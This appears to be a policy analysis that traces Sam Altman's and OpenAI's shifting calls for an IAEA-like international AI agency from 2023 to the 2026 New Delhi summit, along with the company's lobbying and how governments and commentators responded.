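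Blumenthal said that Congress could create ten agencies and the companies' scientists would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and expertise. He added that for every regulatory success you could think of five failures, and that this was true of the IAEA, among others. He then moved on to privacy without asking Altman to respond. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also thought that outsiders could not understand the technology, but he concluded that the industry should write its own rules. The expertise problem is real, but Schmidt's solution would leave the companies to judge themselves.

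Other critics objected to how Congress treated Altman. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, compared the senators' praise to "celebrity worship". Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, said the session did not sound like a hearing about accountability, and Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, found it "disheartening" that Congress was letting chief executives set the terms. International Business Times, which collected these comments, also reported that Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought Altman's suggestions might slow efforts to keep AI in check. These objections don't prove that a licensing agency is a bad idea, but they are a reason to want people other than AI executives to design one.

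Senator Cory Booker worried that a few companies would dominate AI as they had dominated the internet. Altman saw "benefits and danger" in having few developers at the frontier. One benefit was that regulators would have fewer companies to watch. He said that OpenAI spread power by letting other businesses build on its models, and that society as a whole should decide which values those models follow. Booker was not convinced, because the technology would still depend on a few very rich companies.

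### 2023 and 2026 compared

The table compares OpenAI's post with what Altman said in his 2026 speech.

| | May 2023 post | February 2026 speech |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Superintelligence projects, with weaker models exempt | "AI", with no exemption mentioned |
| Trigger | A threshold of capability or compute, with no figure | Not stated |
| Powers | Inspect, require audits, test, restrict deployment, set security levels | Not stated, apart from an ability to respond rapidly |
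| Purpose | Reduce existential risk | International coordination |
| Risk named | Existential risk | Concentrated power, new pathogens and AI-enabled war, none tied directly to the agency |
| Route | Voluntary steps by companies, then national rules, then an international authority | Not stated |
| Commitment | The world is "likely to eventually need" it | OpenAI expects the world "may need" it |

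Only two entries for 2026 clearly replace something from 2023. Altman used almost the same phrase both times, but "for superintelligence efforts" became "for international coordination of AI", which widened the scope and made the purpose vaguer. The change in scope may mean little, because much of the speech was about superintelligence and the audience could have assumed that focus. The change in purpose matters more, because an authority that can restrict deployment does much more than coordinate.

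His commitment to the agency also weakened slightly, from "likely" to "may", while his forecast shortened. In 2023, "Governance of superintelligence" said AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years. In 2026, Altman thought early superintelligence might be about two years away. Despite the shorter forecast, he applied the word "urgently" to regulation in general rather than to the agency.

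The other differences are parts of the 2023 plan that Altman left out but did not criticise, including the joint government project and the cap on capability growth. The joint project would be the hardest to fit into the 2026 speech, because it would merge many competing efforts into one, whereas Altman praised decentralised development.

In 2026 Altman named rapid response as a feature of the agency, which he had not done in 2023. He had said in Abu Dhabi that AI could become dangerous fast, and he had agreed with Graham that a US agency should be more nimble than Congress. But his 2023 proposals relied mainly on prevention, through licences and tests before a model's release. If he now meant an emergency service that acts only after something has gone wrong, that would be a retreat from the 2023 post, in which OpenAI warned against being merely reactive.

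The emphasis on concentrated power was partly new. Altman had discussed it with Booker in 2023, but only because Booker asked, and OpenAI's post treated the public's role mainly as oversight. In 2026 he made concentrated power a main theme of his speech. Soon after mentioning the IAEA, he said, "We can choose to either empower people or concentrate power," according to Business Report (2026). He no longer suggested that having few developers might make them easier to supervise.

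Altman did not mention inspectors or extinction, but the speech lasted only eight minutes, and these omissions are not evidence that he had turned against inspections or stopped worrying about extinction. He still spoke of risks as serious as engineered pathogens and permanent totalitarian rule.

Altman may no longer have supported everything he proposed in 2023. In May 2025 he told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) described that testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. Reporters who wrote in 2026 that he wanted a regulator or an overseer may have been remembering the older proposal. He may not have still supported the exemption for weaker models either. The speech gave a small Indian AI company no reason to conclude that an international agency would inspect it, but Altman did not promise that it would be exempt.

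## What did Altman and OpenAI ask of governments between 2023 and the summit?

On 25 July 2024, a year after his world tour, Altman published an article in the Washington Post called "Who will control the future of AI?" He recalled speaking about something like the IAEA, but now called it "just one potential model". The two other models he offered were a network of national AI safety institutes and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

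### Two alternatives to an inspectorate

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain, the United States, Japan and other countries began setting them up in late 2023. A network of institutes could share methods and results, so that a country with few experts could rely on another's tests. But each institute answers to its own government and generally depends on developers for access to their models, so a network would not give British testers the right to enter a laboratory in California.

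Altman's other example, ICANN, is even less like an inspectorate. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) reports him noting that the US government set it up in 1998, when the web was still young, "to standardize how we navigate the digital world". ICANN is a non-profit corporation, not a treaty organisation. It makes sure that a web address leads to the same place everywhere but does not check whether websites are dangerous. Companies that sell web addresses follow its rules because they need a place in the system it runs. AI developers don't need a central directory to train a model, so an ICANN for AI would have to control something else they need, such as chips.

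Neither alternative would do the IAEA's main job of checking states' declarations and reporting false ones to other governments. They would be better at coordination, the purpose Altman gave in New Delhi for "something like the IAEA". He may have kept the older model's name while wanting something closer to the newer ones, though he has not said so.

### The coalition against authoritarian AI

Altman's main argument in the article was that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian governments would, with "no third option". According to *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024), he wanted a US-led coalition with strong security against theft, far more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment. He mentioned the IAEA under the last of his four proposals, which was for new ways to set global norms.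 According to Maginative's *Sam Altman Advocates for U.S. Leadership in AI Development*, he wanted these to include poorer countries that earlier technologies had left behind.

The IAEA is an awkward model for such a coalition, because both the United States and the Soviet Union were members for most of the Cold War. An agency with members from only one side could set standards for them, but it could not inspect a Chinese laboratory. Altman had told senators in 2023 that American standards could spread abroad, and he might have hoped that other countries would similarly join after the coalition had written the rules. He did not explain how China would come to accept rules designed to keep it behind.

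Before the summit, Altman had already called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and complained to Axios that governments were not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants". But the work he treated as urgent then was winning the AI race and building infrastructure. In New Delhi, he described regulation as urgent.

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for mandatory safety rules, called the safety part of Altman's op-ed "vaporware" in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. It said he was asking for investments that would help his business, plus an international organisation that might appear "in the distant future", but credited him with raising cybersecurity and export controls. Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion" that deserved subsidies, according to GZERO Media's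 *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, noted that he worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI, but not about those companies taking it from the people who made it.

The complaint about timing is the most serious of these. Altman gave no date for the international body and asked for no domestic safety law in the meantime. OpenAI's response to laws that governments proposed can help show whether that was an oversight or a policy.

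### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts its heaviest duties on those it classes as "high-risk", including human oversight and records that let officials trace how a system works. In June 2023, while Altman was still touring capitals, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission. One was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022. It asked them to:

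- avoid treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, as high-risk by default
- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text for a human's, and rely on labelling instead
- let companies make safety updates without a fresh assessment each time
- exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions for a person to check

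In its first request, OpenAI made a good point about the draft's wording. The draft exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, but not if it had "sufficient reasons to consider" that people might misuse the system. A company that investigated misuse would therefore be worse off than one that never looked. OpenAI suggested exempting providers that banned high-risk uses, regularly assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

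Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that this amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed to make them a legal minimum. That is a little unfair, because under OpenAI's wording, two of its own practices would have become legal conditions of the exemption. But the conditions were vague, and any company that met them would have been exempt from a much longer list of duties.

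The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the network European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for much the same thing, and the documents can't show whose arguments persuaded the legislators.

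Parliament also created a separate category for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. Their developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose the use of copyrighted training material. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the new category. This is the clearest case in these years of OpenAI accepting binding rules for its own models. However, in May 2023 Altman said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and then took it back.

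The accusation of hypocrisy depends partly on timing. OpenAI wrote the white paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, so the company was not giving Brussels and the Senate different messages at the same time. However, Altman made his threat in London in the same month as his testimony.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 is a harder case for OpenAI because it was specifically about frontier models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill to stop people from using AI to attack critical infrastructure, develop chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, or automate crime. It would have required developers to adopt safety and security protocols, which the state's attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models could have enforced. Altman's 2023 plan for a licensing agency was stricter but had the same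 targets. One of the two dangerous capabilities he had described to the U.S. Senate was helping to create biological agents.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely, but argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because these were a matter of national security and the agencies had the expertise. He said that if states competed for the few qualified people, every agency would be weaker. He also warned of a "patchwork of state laws" and of engineers leaving California. He said states could still deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centres.

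Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. This is nearly right, because although Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's role and the new board, he objected to all of them on the grounds that a state would be in charge. He did not argue that the protocols themselves were unreasonable.

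If OpenAI objected only to the level of government, it should have been asking Congress for something similar. Kwon said the company supported federal regulation and named three bills it had endorsed. As he described them, one backed the new US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research computing, and the third paid for AI education. None of them would have required a developer to make a model safe. He also cited President Biden's executive order on AI and the voluntary safety commitments that leading laboratories had made to the White House.

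Senator Scott Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the California Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations." Other AI companies, Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California had also opposed the bill, so OpenAI's opposition may have made little difference to the result.

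### Washington in 2025

By early 2025 Donald Trump was president again and wanted to remove obstacles to AI development. His administration asked for suggestions for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied in a letter dated 13 March from its vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025), which shows what kind of federal rules the company now had in mind.

Lehane proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee the scheme, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Officials would learn about the companies' newest models and their risks, and coordinate technical standards for testing frontier models and protecting national security. In return, companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from some legal liability.

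Participating companies would also get federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. This would exempt them from state rules on the security of frontier models, and Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example. He counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that they burdened American companies more than Chinese ones, because states could more easily enforce them against American companies. He acknowledged that only Congress could grant pre-emption.

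Seven months earlier, Kwon had said that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. Lehane now proposed that the federal government stop states from regulating them and make its own scheme voluntary for companies. The case for this was that the new administration was unlikely to support licensing, and a voluntary scheme would at least keep officials informed about what the laboratories were building. But under the exchange Lehane described, states would lose the power to make binding rules, while companies could later take back anything they gave up.

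Abroad, Lehane wanted to sort countries into three tiers. Those committed to "democratic AI principles" would have the freest access to American chips and models, those with a record of letting chips leak would face tighter security, and China and its allies would get nothing. This looks a little like the supply deals that led to nuclear safeguards, except that China, the country OpenAI feared most, could not take part on any terms.

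Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May for a hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). In his prepared statement, he forecast artificial general intelligence before the end of Trump's presidency but did not propose any national or international agency. He called for more infrastructure and for American-led AI to prevail over authoritarian AI.

Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, described SB 1047 as "overwhelmingly defeated", though the legislature had passed it. He then asked how harmful it would be to copy the EU with a "heavy handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He argued that good models need computing power, research and data, and that if rules held American companies back on any of these, people would use a better product from somewhere else.

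Cruz had asked about approval by the government, so Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, goes too far in summarising Altman's answer as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their own systems before release. The answer was still a large change, because the licence Altman had recommended in 2023 was itself a form of prior approval. He could have said that he still wanted it for the most powerful systems and objected only to a general requirement, but he did not. Perhaps he saw no point, since Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, soon remarked that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval either.

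When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that "some policy is good", but added that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards, he answered, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, all technology executives, said yes. Altman preferred that the industry work out standards first and a public body adopt them afterwards.

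Altman's written answers were even more cautious. When one senator asked whether society needed guardrails to prevent harmful uses of AI, he replied, "Yes and we have usage policies", meaning OpenAI's own terms for its customers.

### Two sets of rules

In November 2025, three months before the New Delhi summit, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) distinguished two cases. In one, AI would behave like earlier technologies, and ordinary policy would be enough. OpenAI thought that most developers, and almost all uses of AI at that level of capability, should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and no "50-state patchwork".

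OpenAI expected ordinary regulation to achieve little if superintelligence arrived faster than society could adapt. It said companies would probably need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments, and with agencies such as the safety institutes, especially on bioterrorism and on AI that improves itself. This resembles the network Altman had suggested in 2024. In its recommendations, OpenAI did not mention the IAEA or any new international organisation. But it went further than Altman's testimony by saying that nobody should deploy a superintelligence without being able to control it, and that safety research could inform a decision about whether "the whole field should slow development".

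OpenAI also asked frontier laboratories to agree on safety principles and called for an "AI resilience ecosystem", modelled on how cybersecurity developed around the internet. Resilience was already company policy when Altman made it one of the three themes of his New Delhi speech.

### Is OpenAI inconsistent?

Leufer and the Center for AI Policy accuse OpenAI of supporting strict rules when they are international and far away, and resisting them when a legislature is about to vote. In their view, a distant agency places no burden on the company now and makes it look responsible. OpenAI's answer, taken together from Kwon's letter and the November recommendations, is that it has always wanted a single standard limited to the most capable systems, instead of many local rules covering everything.

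OpenAI wanted an inspectorate only for the most capable systems, which explains much of what it asked of governments. GPT-3 was far below any threshold the company had in mind, so it could oppose heavy duties for that model in Brussels and still want superintelligence inspected. This also explains its call in November for light rules on ordinary AI, but not its opposition to SB 1047, which was about frontier models.

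To justify opposing state rules, OpenAI has to rely on its other argument, that there should be a single national standard. Fifty different safety regimes would be a real nuisance, and a state can't negotiate with China. But the critics have the better case here, because a company that opposes state rules on the grounds that it wants national ones should be willing to say what the national ones would require. In 2024 Kwon pointed to federal bills that put no safety duties on developers, and in 2025 Lehane asked for a voluntary scheme.

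OpenAI's position on national regulation matters for the IAEA idea because its 2023 plan called for national rules first and an international authority later. Its 2025 proposals stayed at the plan's first, voluntary stage and would have blocked US states from moving beyond it. An international inspectorate would also need national laws, since inspectors can't enter a private data centre unless the country's government requires the owner to admit them.

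Critics say OpenAI never meant it, but that is harder to establish. Altman told the Senate that he had changed his mind as he "learned more about how the world works", and he may sincerely have come to fear bad regulation. That fear was also convenient, since he was about to spend heavily on data centres. The documents show what OpenAI requested, which is consistent with either motive.

OpenAI later wrote that it had "long believed" there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to help coordinate leading AI efforts. That is a fair description of its position in 2023 and, less so, in July 2024, but neither Altman's prepared testimony of May 2025 nor the November recommendations mentioned such an organisation. He revived the idea in New Delhi. His call for urgent regulation was a sharper change, since he had told senators nine months earlier that he was "nervous about standards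 being set too early". He didn't name any rule he wanted, so the call didn't commit OpenAI to anything it had opposed in California or Washington.

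## How did delegates and commentators respond?

Few people responded to Altman's remark about the IAEA. Politicians, executives and campaigners said a good deal that week about international rules for AI, but they mostly repeated positions they already held. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, made the bluntest statement the day after Altman spoke, rejecting global governance of AI without mentioning Altman.

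### Comments on the remark itself

The most detailed comment is a single paragraph in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, a blog post by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS considered Altman's suggestion the most notable call for international cooperation at the summit and noted that he was reviving an idea from 2023. It was unsure how such a body would work in practice, because the US government had ruled out global governance and UN agencies might not keep up with AI development.

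American opposition is the harder of these problems. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, so inspections would depend on its consent. The worry about UN agencies would apply only if the body were part of the UN, and Altman never said it should be. But a rapid response was the only feature he asked for, so a slow agency would fail by his own standard.

Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, came close to replying directly. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that she told the conference Altman might nominally support "regulation", but only in a cosmetic form that relies on voluntary standards instead of legal duties. She was talking about regulation in general, not about an international agency. Her description fits OpenAI's 2025 requests to Washington quite well, but it fits the 2023 plan badly, because an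 agency that can take away a developer's licence is not cosmetic. The New Delhi remark could fit either description, as Altman did not say whether anyone would have to obey the new body.

Some reporters put the remark in context without judging the idea. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, Altman and Hassabis' latest warning* treated it as one more in a series of worried statements from Silicon Valley, and NDTV presented it as a point of agreement between Altman and other speakers. An AFP story in Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*, added that many researchers and campaigners wanted stronger action, though it was referring to AI's problems generally.

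The remark's vagueness probably explains much of the response. Altman said in New Delhi that the world "may need something like" the IAEA, which left little to attack or support. In 2023 OpenAI had described inspections, audits and a threshold, and critics could argue with each of them.

### The American position

Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which published his speech as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Accounts differ on the date of the speech. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives 19 February, the day of Altman's speech. But AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, published in Daily Tribune, and NBC News's *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026) both report that he spoke on Friday, which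 was the 20th. The 20th is almost certainly right, because AFP and NBC News were covering the summit as it happened.

Kratsios's wording suggests that he was not answering Altman, although he could have been. "As the Trump Administration has now said many times," he began, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The only international forum he criticised by name was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which he accused of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear".

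He argued that AI adoption would suffer under "bureaucracies and centralized control", and that policy focused on "speculative risks" protects the leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also said that rules made in the name of safety make it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control", and that governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people.

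The argument for local rules is convincing for schools, hospitals and hiring, where countries want different things. The day before, Altman had described the danger of someone using a freely available model to make a pathogen. The argument is much weaker for that danger, because a pathogen can spread beyond the country that failed to prevent it. Kratsios did not discuss such a case.

Kratsios and Altman both feared tyranny if AI gave somebody too much power. Altman worried about a single company or country having that power and thought an international body might help, while Kratsios worried that the body itself would have too much power.

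Kratsios also told other governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". That leaves very little room for any version of Altman's idea, since an agency that only coordinates could be dismissed as symbolic and one with inspectors as a sacrifice of self-determination.

Kratsios also compared AI to nuclear technology, but for the opposite purpose. Altman had cited it as something the world learned to control, while Kratsios said AI must not become what nuclear power was "for many decades", a source of abundance that people abandoned out of fear. The two lessons are compatible, since the IAEA promotes nuclear technology as well as inspecting it. In an April 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*, Rafael Grossi, the agency's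 head, gave a recent example of this promotion. He had discovered that the World Bank refused to finance nuclear power, went to see its president, and eventually got the ban lifted. Grossi also joked that the Trump administration had sorted international organisations into those it liked, those that were "a bit naughty" and those that were bad, and that his was in the first group. If that is even roughly true, American officials' reasons for disliking global governance of AI do not extend to the IAEA.

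Kratsios did accept some domestic regulation. He said that rules were necessary to earn the public's trust, and that the administration was working with legislators on a national framework to protect children, intellectual property and workers and to prevent censorship. He preferred rules for particular uses and industries, similar to what IBM's Christina Montgomery had recommended to the Senate in 2023. Both approaches leave a gap for models that are dangerous in themselves.

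### AI sovereignty on American technology

Kratsios instead offered other countries "AI sovereignty", which he defined as owning and using the best available technology to benefit one's own people. He thought that it was unrealistic for any country to build everything itself, from chips to models, and that governments should buy the best American components now while letting their own companies develop theirs. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American firms and the data centres they would build abroad.

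The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the programmes behind the offer. The Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in its export packages. A new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. A World Bank fund and several American agencies would help to pay. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would help industry develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

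This partly resembles the supply deals that led to nuclear safeguards. The United States could likewise attach safety conditions to its AI exports, but Kratsios mentioned none. He promised buyers that their sensitive data would stay within their borders and under their control, which appeals to customers but does not restrain developers.

Some people at the summit did not accept that buying American technology would make a country sovereign. Jett and Perlo report a backlash when Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that American technology should be the "bedrock" on which allies build. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, argued in his keynote that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier could withdraw the service. Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that he did not want "two hegemons" each controlling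 part of the world.

An IAEA-like body would address Bengio's concerns better than Mensch's. If it had authority over both the United States and China, it might keep either from using AI to dominate other countries. But an inspector who certified an American model as safe could not stop its owner from cutting off a French hospital's access to it.

India moved closer to the United States on the day of Kratsios's speech by joining Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that wants a secure supply of chips and the minerals used to make them. Nolan lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel among the existing members. So the US administration was willing to cooperate with other governments on AI, provided that it chose the partners and the cooperation was about supply.

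### India, France, China and the UN

Modi, Macron and Guterres all spoke on 19 February, the same day as Altman. According to The Independent's *Sam Altman warns open-source AI could enable pathogens*, Modi called for the world to develop AI as a "global common good" and urged countries to set shared standards. An agency for "international coordination" could write such standards. But Modi's plan for AI also had a pillar called national sovereignty, under which "data belongs to those who generate it", which suggests a separate worry about foreign companies profiting from Indian data. He wanted AI "democratised", especially in the Global South. Altman used the same word in his speech, and the two men agreed more clearly on this than on an agency.

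Macron argued that democratic nations should help to shape global rules and not leave them to market forces. He meant France and India in particular, which he said "must stay together". In his opening remarks he praised India for developing small language models that run on smartphones, and said that India and Europe had both chosen independence. Macron gave the idea of international rules more support than Kratsios did. But a group of democracies could not inspect China, and neither could the coalition Altman proposed in 2024.

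China sent a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang. IAPS reports that Chen spoke in favour of closer cooperation on global AI governance and promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's own statement of principles. He also praised open-source AI. He did not mention the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had announced at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, although a summit about AI in poorer countries would have been an obvious place to recruit members. His delegation was smaller than the one China sent to Paris in 2025 and made fewer announcements. The Lunar New Year holiday may explain that, and there were reports beforehand that China meant to watch and learn.

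Of the two leading AI powers, China was thus more open to international governance, at least in principle. It is much less clear whether China would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, and Chen is not reported to have addressed this.

Guterres warned the summit against letting a few countries, or "the whims of a few billionaires", decide the future of AI. The Independent noted a similarity to Altman's warning about concentrated power. Guterres and Altman agreed that no single country should control AI, but Altman runs one of the companies whose influence Guterres wanted to limit. The secretary-general proposed a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The next morning he announced that the UN had confirmed the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI that aimed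 to "make human control a technical reality".

The UN modelled that panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments. Such a body can tell governments what the dangers are, but it does not check compliance. The panel would give the UN expert advice, and the fund would help it spread the benefits of AI. Guterres did not propose inspections in either plan.

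Grossi's interview in April is the closest thing to a response from the IAEA, though nobody asked him about Altman. Grossi, who was then running to succeed Guterres, said that specialised agencies work well when member states have agreed on a well-defined mandate and the agency provides a service that no country can provide alone, as in civil aviation, shipping and telecommunications. He noted that people were now talking about AI in this context, but called it "a bigger debate than that".

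Altman's proposal was not ready by Grossi's test, because governments at the New Delhi summit had not agreed on what an AI agency would be for. Altman offered only the word "coordination", which would not have settled the question. Aviation authorities, by contrast, agree on what they need from each other because aircraft have to cross borders.

Grossi also described a case of rapid response. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, he went to the threatened nuclear plants without first asking for a special session of the Board. If he had asked, he said, "I would be still waiting for an approval". It still took five or six months of talks to station his staff at the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian troops had seized. So his agency can move faster than its formal procedures, but only if its head will take risks and the governments concerned let the staff in.

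### What other company heads said

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, came closest to Altman's call for regulation. In a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, he said that research on AI's threats "needs to be done urgently" and that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks". A company could use the words "smart" and "real" to oppose almost any particular rule, but Hassabis also said the most serious threats called for "robust guardrails". On stage he recommended a scientific approach, with researchers first finding out what AI systems can do and then building monitoring to match. He did not propose an agency at the time, but in July he called for a US-led watchdog to screen the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

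Anthropic's Amodei expected AI to enlarge the economy so quickly that it might cause "a time of disruption". He asked governments and companies to work together more closely. Sundar Pichai said governments had a "vital role" as regulators and as users of AI in public services. These quotations come from a collection of speeches in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and none refers to an international body.

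Nikesh Arora, who heads the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, may have made the best case for an IAEA-like body, though he did not propose one. He said AI was "accelerating faster than our institutions, our governance frameworks, and even our intuition", and that companies were favouring speed over trust. He named accountability for AI agents as the first problem to solve.

Most of the other executives talked about investment. Brad Smith of Microsoft, for example, wanted data centres, electricity and training for the Global South, and said his company was on pace to spend $50 billion on AI there by the end of the decade. Executives had good commercial reasons to focus on investment in New Delhi, so their silence on an agency is weak evidence that they opposed one.

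### The New Delhi Declaration

Governments agreed to much less than Altman had suggested. The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, has seven themes, including energy efficiency and access to computing. Under each theme, the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary platform, charter or set of principles. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text, which does not contain the words "frontier", "safety", "risk" or "regulation".

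The passage on secure and trusted AI is the most relevant to an inspectorate. It recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". It also mentions a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country may adapt. Governments could use these to test models, but developers would not have to submit their models for testing.

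The signatories in effect took up the IAEA's job of spreading a useful technology and left out its other job, checking that the technology isn't used for weapons. Diplomats had presumably settled most of the wording before Altman spoke, and India had spent months planning a summit about access, so the omission was not a rebuff to him.

Published counts of the endorsers range from 88 to 92 because countries kept joining. The best figure is 92, from the ministry's current list of 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN fund for agriculture. On 21 February there were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), which matches the total of 88 from the state broadcaster News On AIR. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 91. Global Government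 Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which fits that stage if its reporter overlooked IFAD.

The declaration's endorsers include the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine. Iran and Israel also endorsed it, although they and the United States had been at war over the Iranian nuclear programme that the IAEA was trying to inspect. The declaration imposes no obligations, which made it easier to get such governments to endorse it.

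Even so, the American signature was not certain, since the United States had refused to join the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. Brookings read it as a possible sign that the administration would accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. American officials were also already running part of a modest form of international coordination when Altman spoke, as CAISI still convened an international network of safety institutes. Altman had named that kind of network in 2024 as an alternative to the IAEA.

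### The companies' commitments

On the day of Altman's speech, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, as well as the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

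They promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, to help officials understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve the testing of their models in neglected languages and cultures.

These promises are much milder than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to IAPS, developers there promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

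The difference matters because inspectors need a standard to check against. A company that has written down which risks it considers intolerable has given them a starting point, even if it chose the limits itself. The New Delhi promises concern economic statistics and languages, and a company could keep both while its model helped someone build a weapon.

But IAPS found that several signatories to the Seoul commitments had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised, and that companies varied in how far they let outsiders evaluate their models. Nearly all the leading Western developers signed, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only one Chinese frontier company, Zhipu, among the signatories. No one could penalise a company for falling short. These shortcomings are a fair argument for some kind of outside body, and a stronger one than Altman offered in his speech.

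### Indian analysts and safety campaigners

Indian analysts mostly discussed the direction of the summits. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh traces what each meeting added. Bletchley Park led to safety institutes and an international scientific report. Seoul connected the institutes and obtained the company commitments. Paris widened the agenda to the public interest and access to infrastructure, and by New Delhi the main subject was putting AI to use.

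Amlan Mohanty, a fellow at Carnegie India who advises the Indian government on AI policy, thought the two company commitments reflected a broader idea of safety. He told Jett and Perlo that safety was no longer only about malicious use, cybersecurity or national security, and that governments also needed data on jobs and economic change to make good policy.

Mohanty is right that officials need such data. But a broad definition of safety can hide how little governments have done about the original problem, and the New Delhi results added nothing on malicious use or loss of control. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* was less critical and called the earlier summits' concerns "theoretical hazards".

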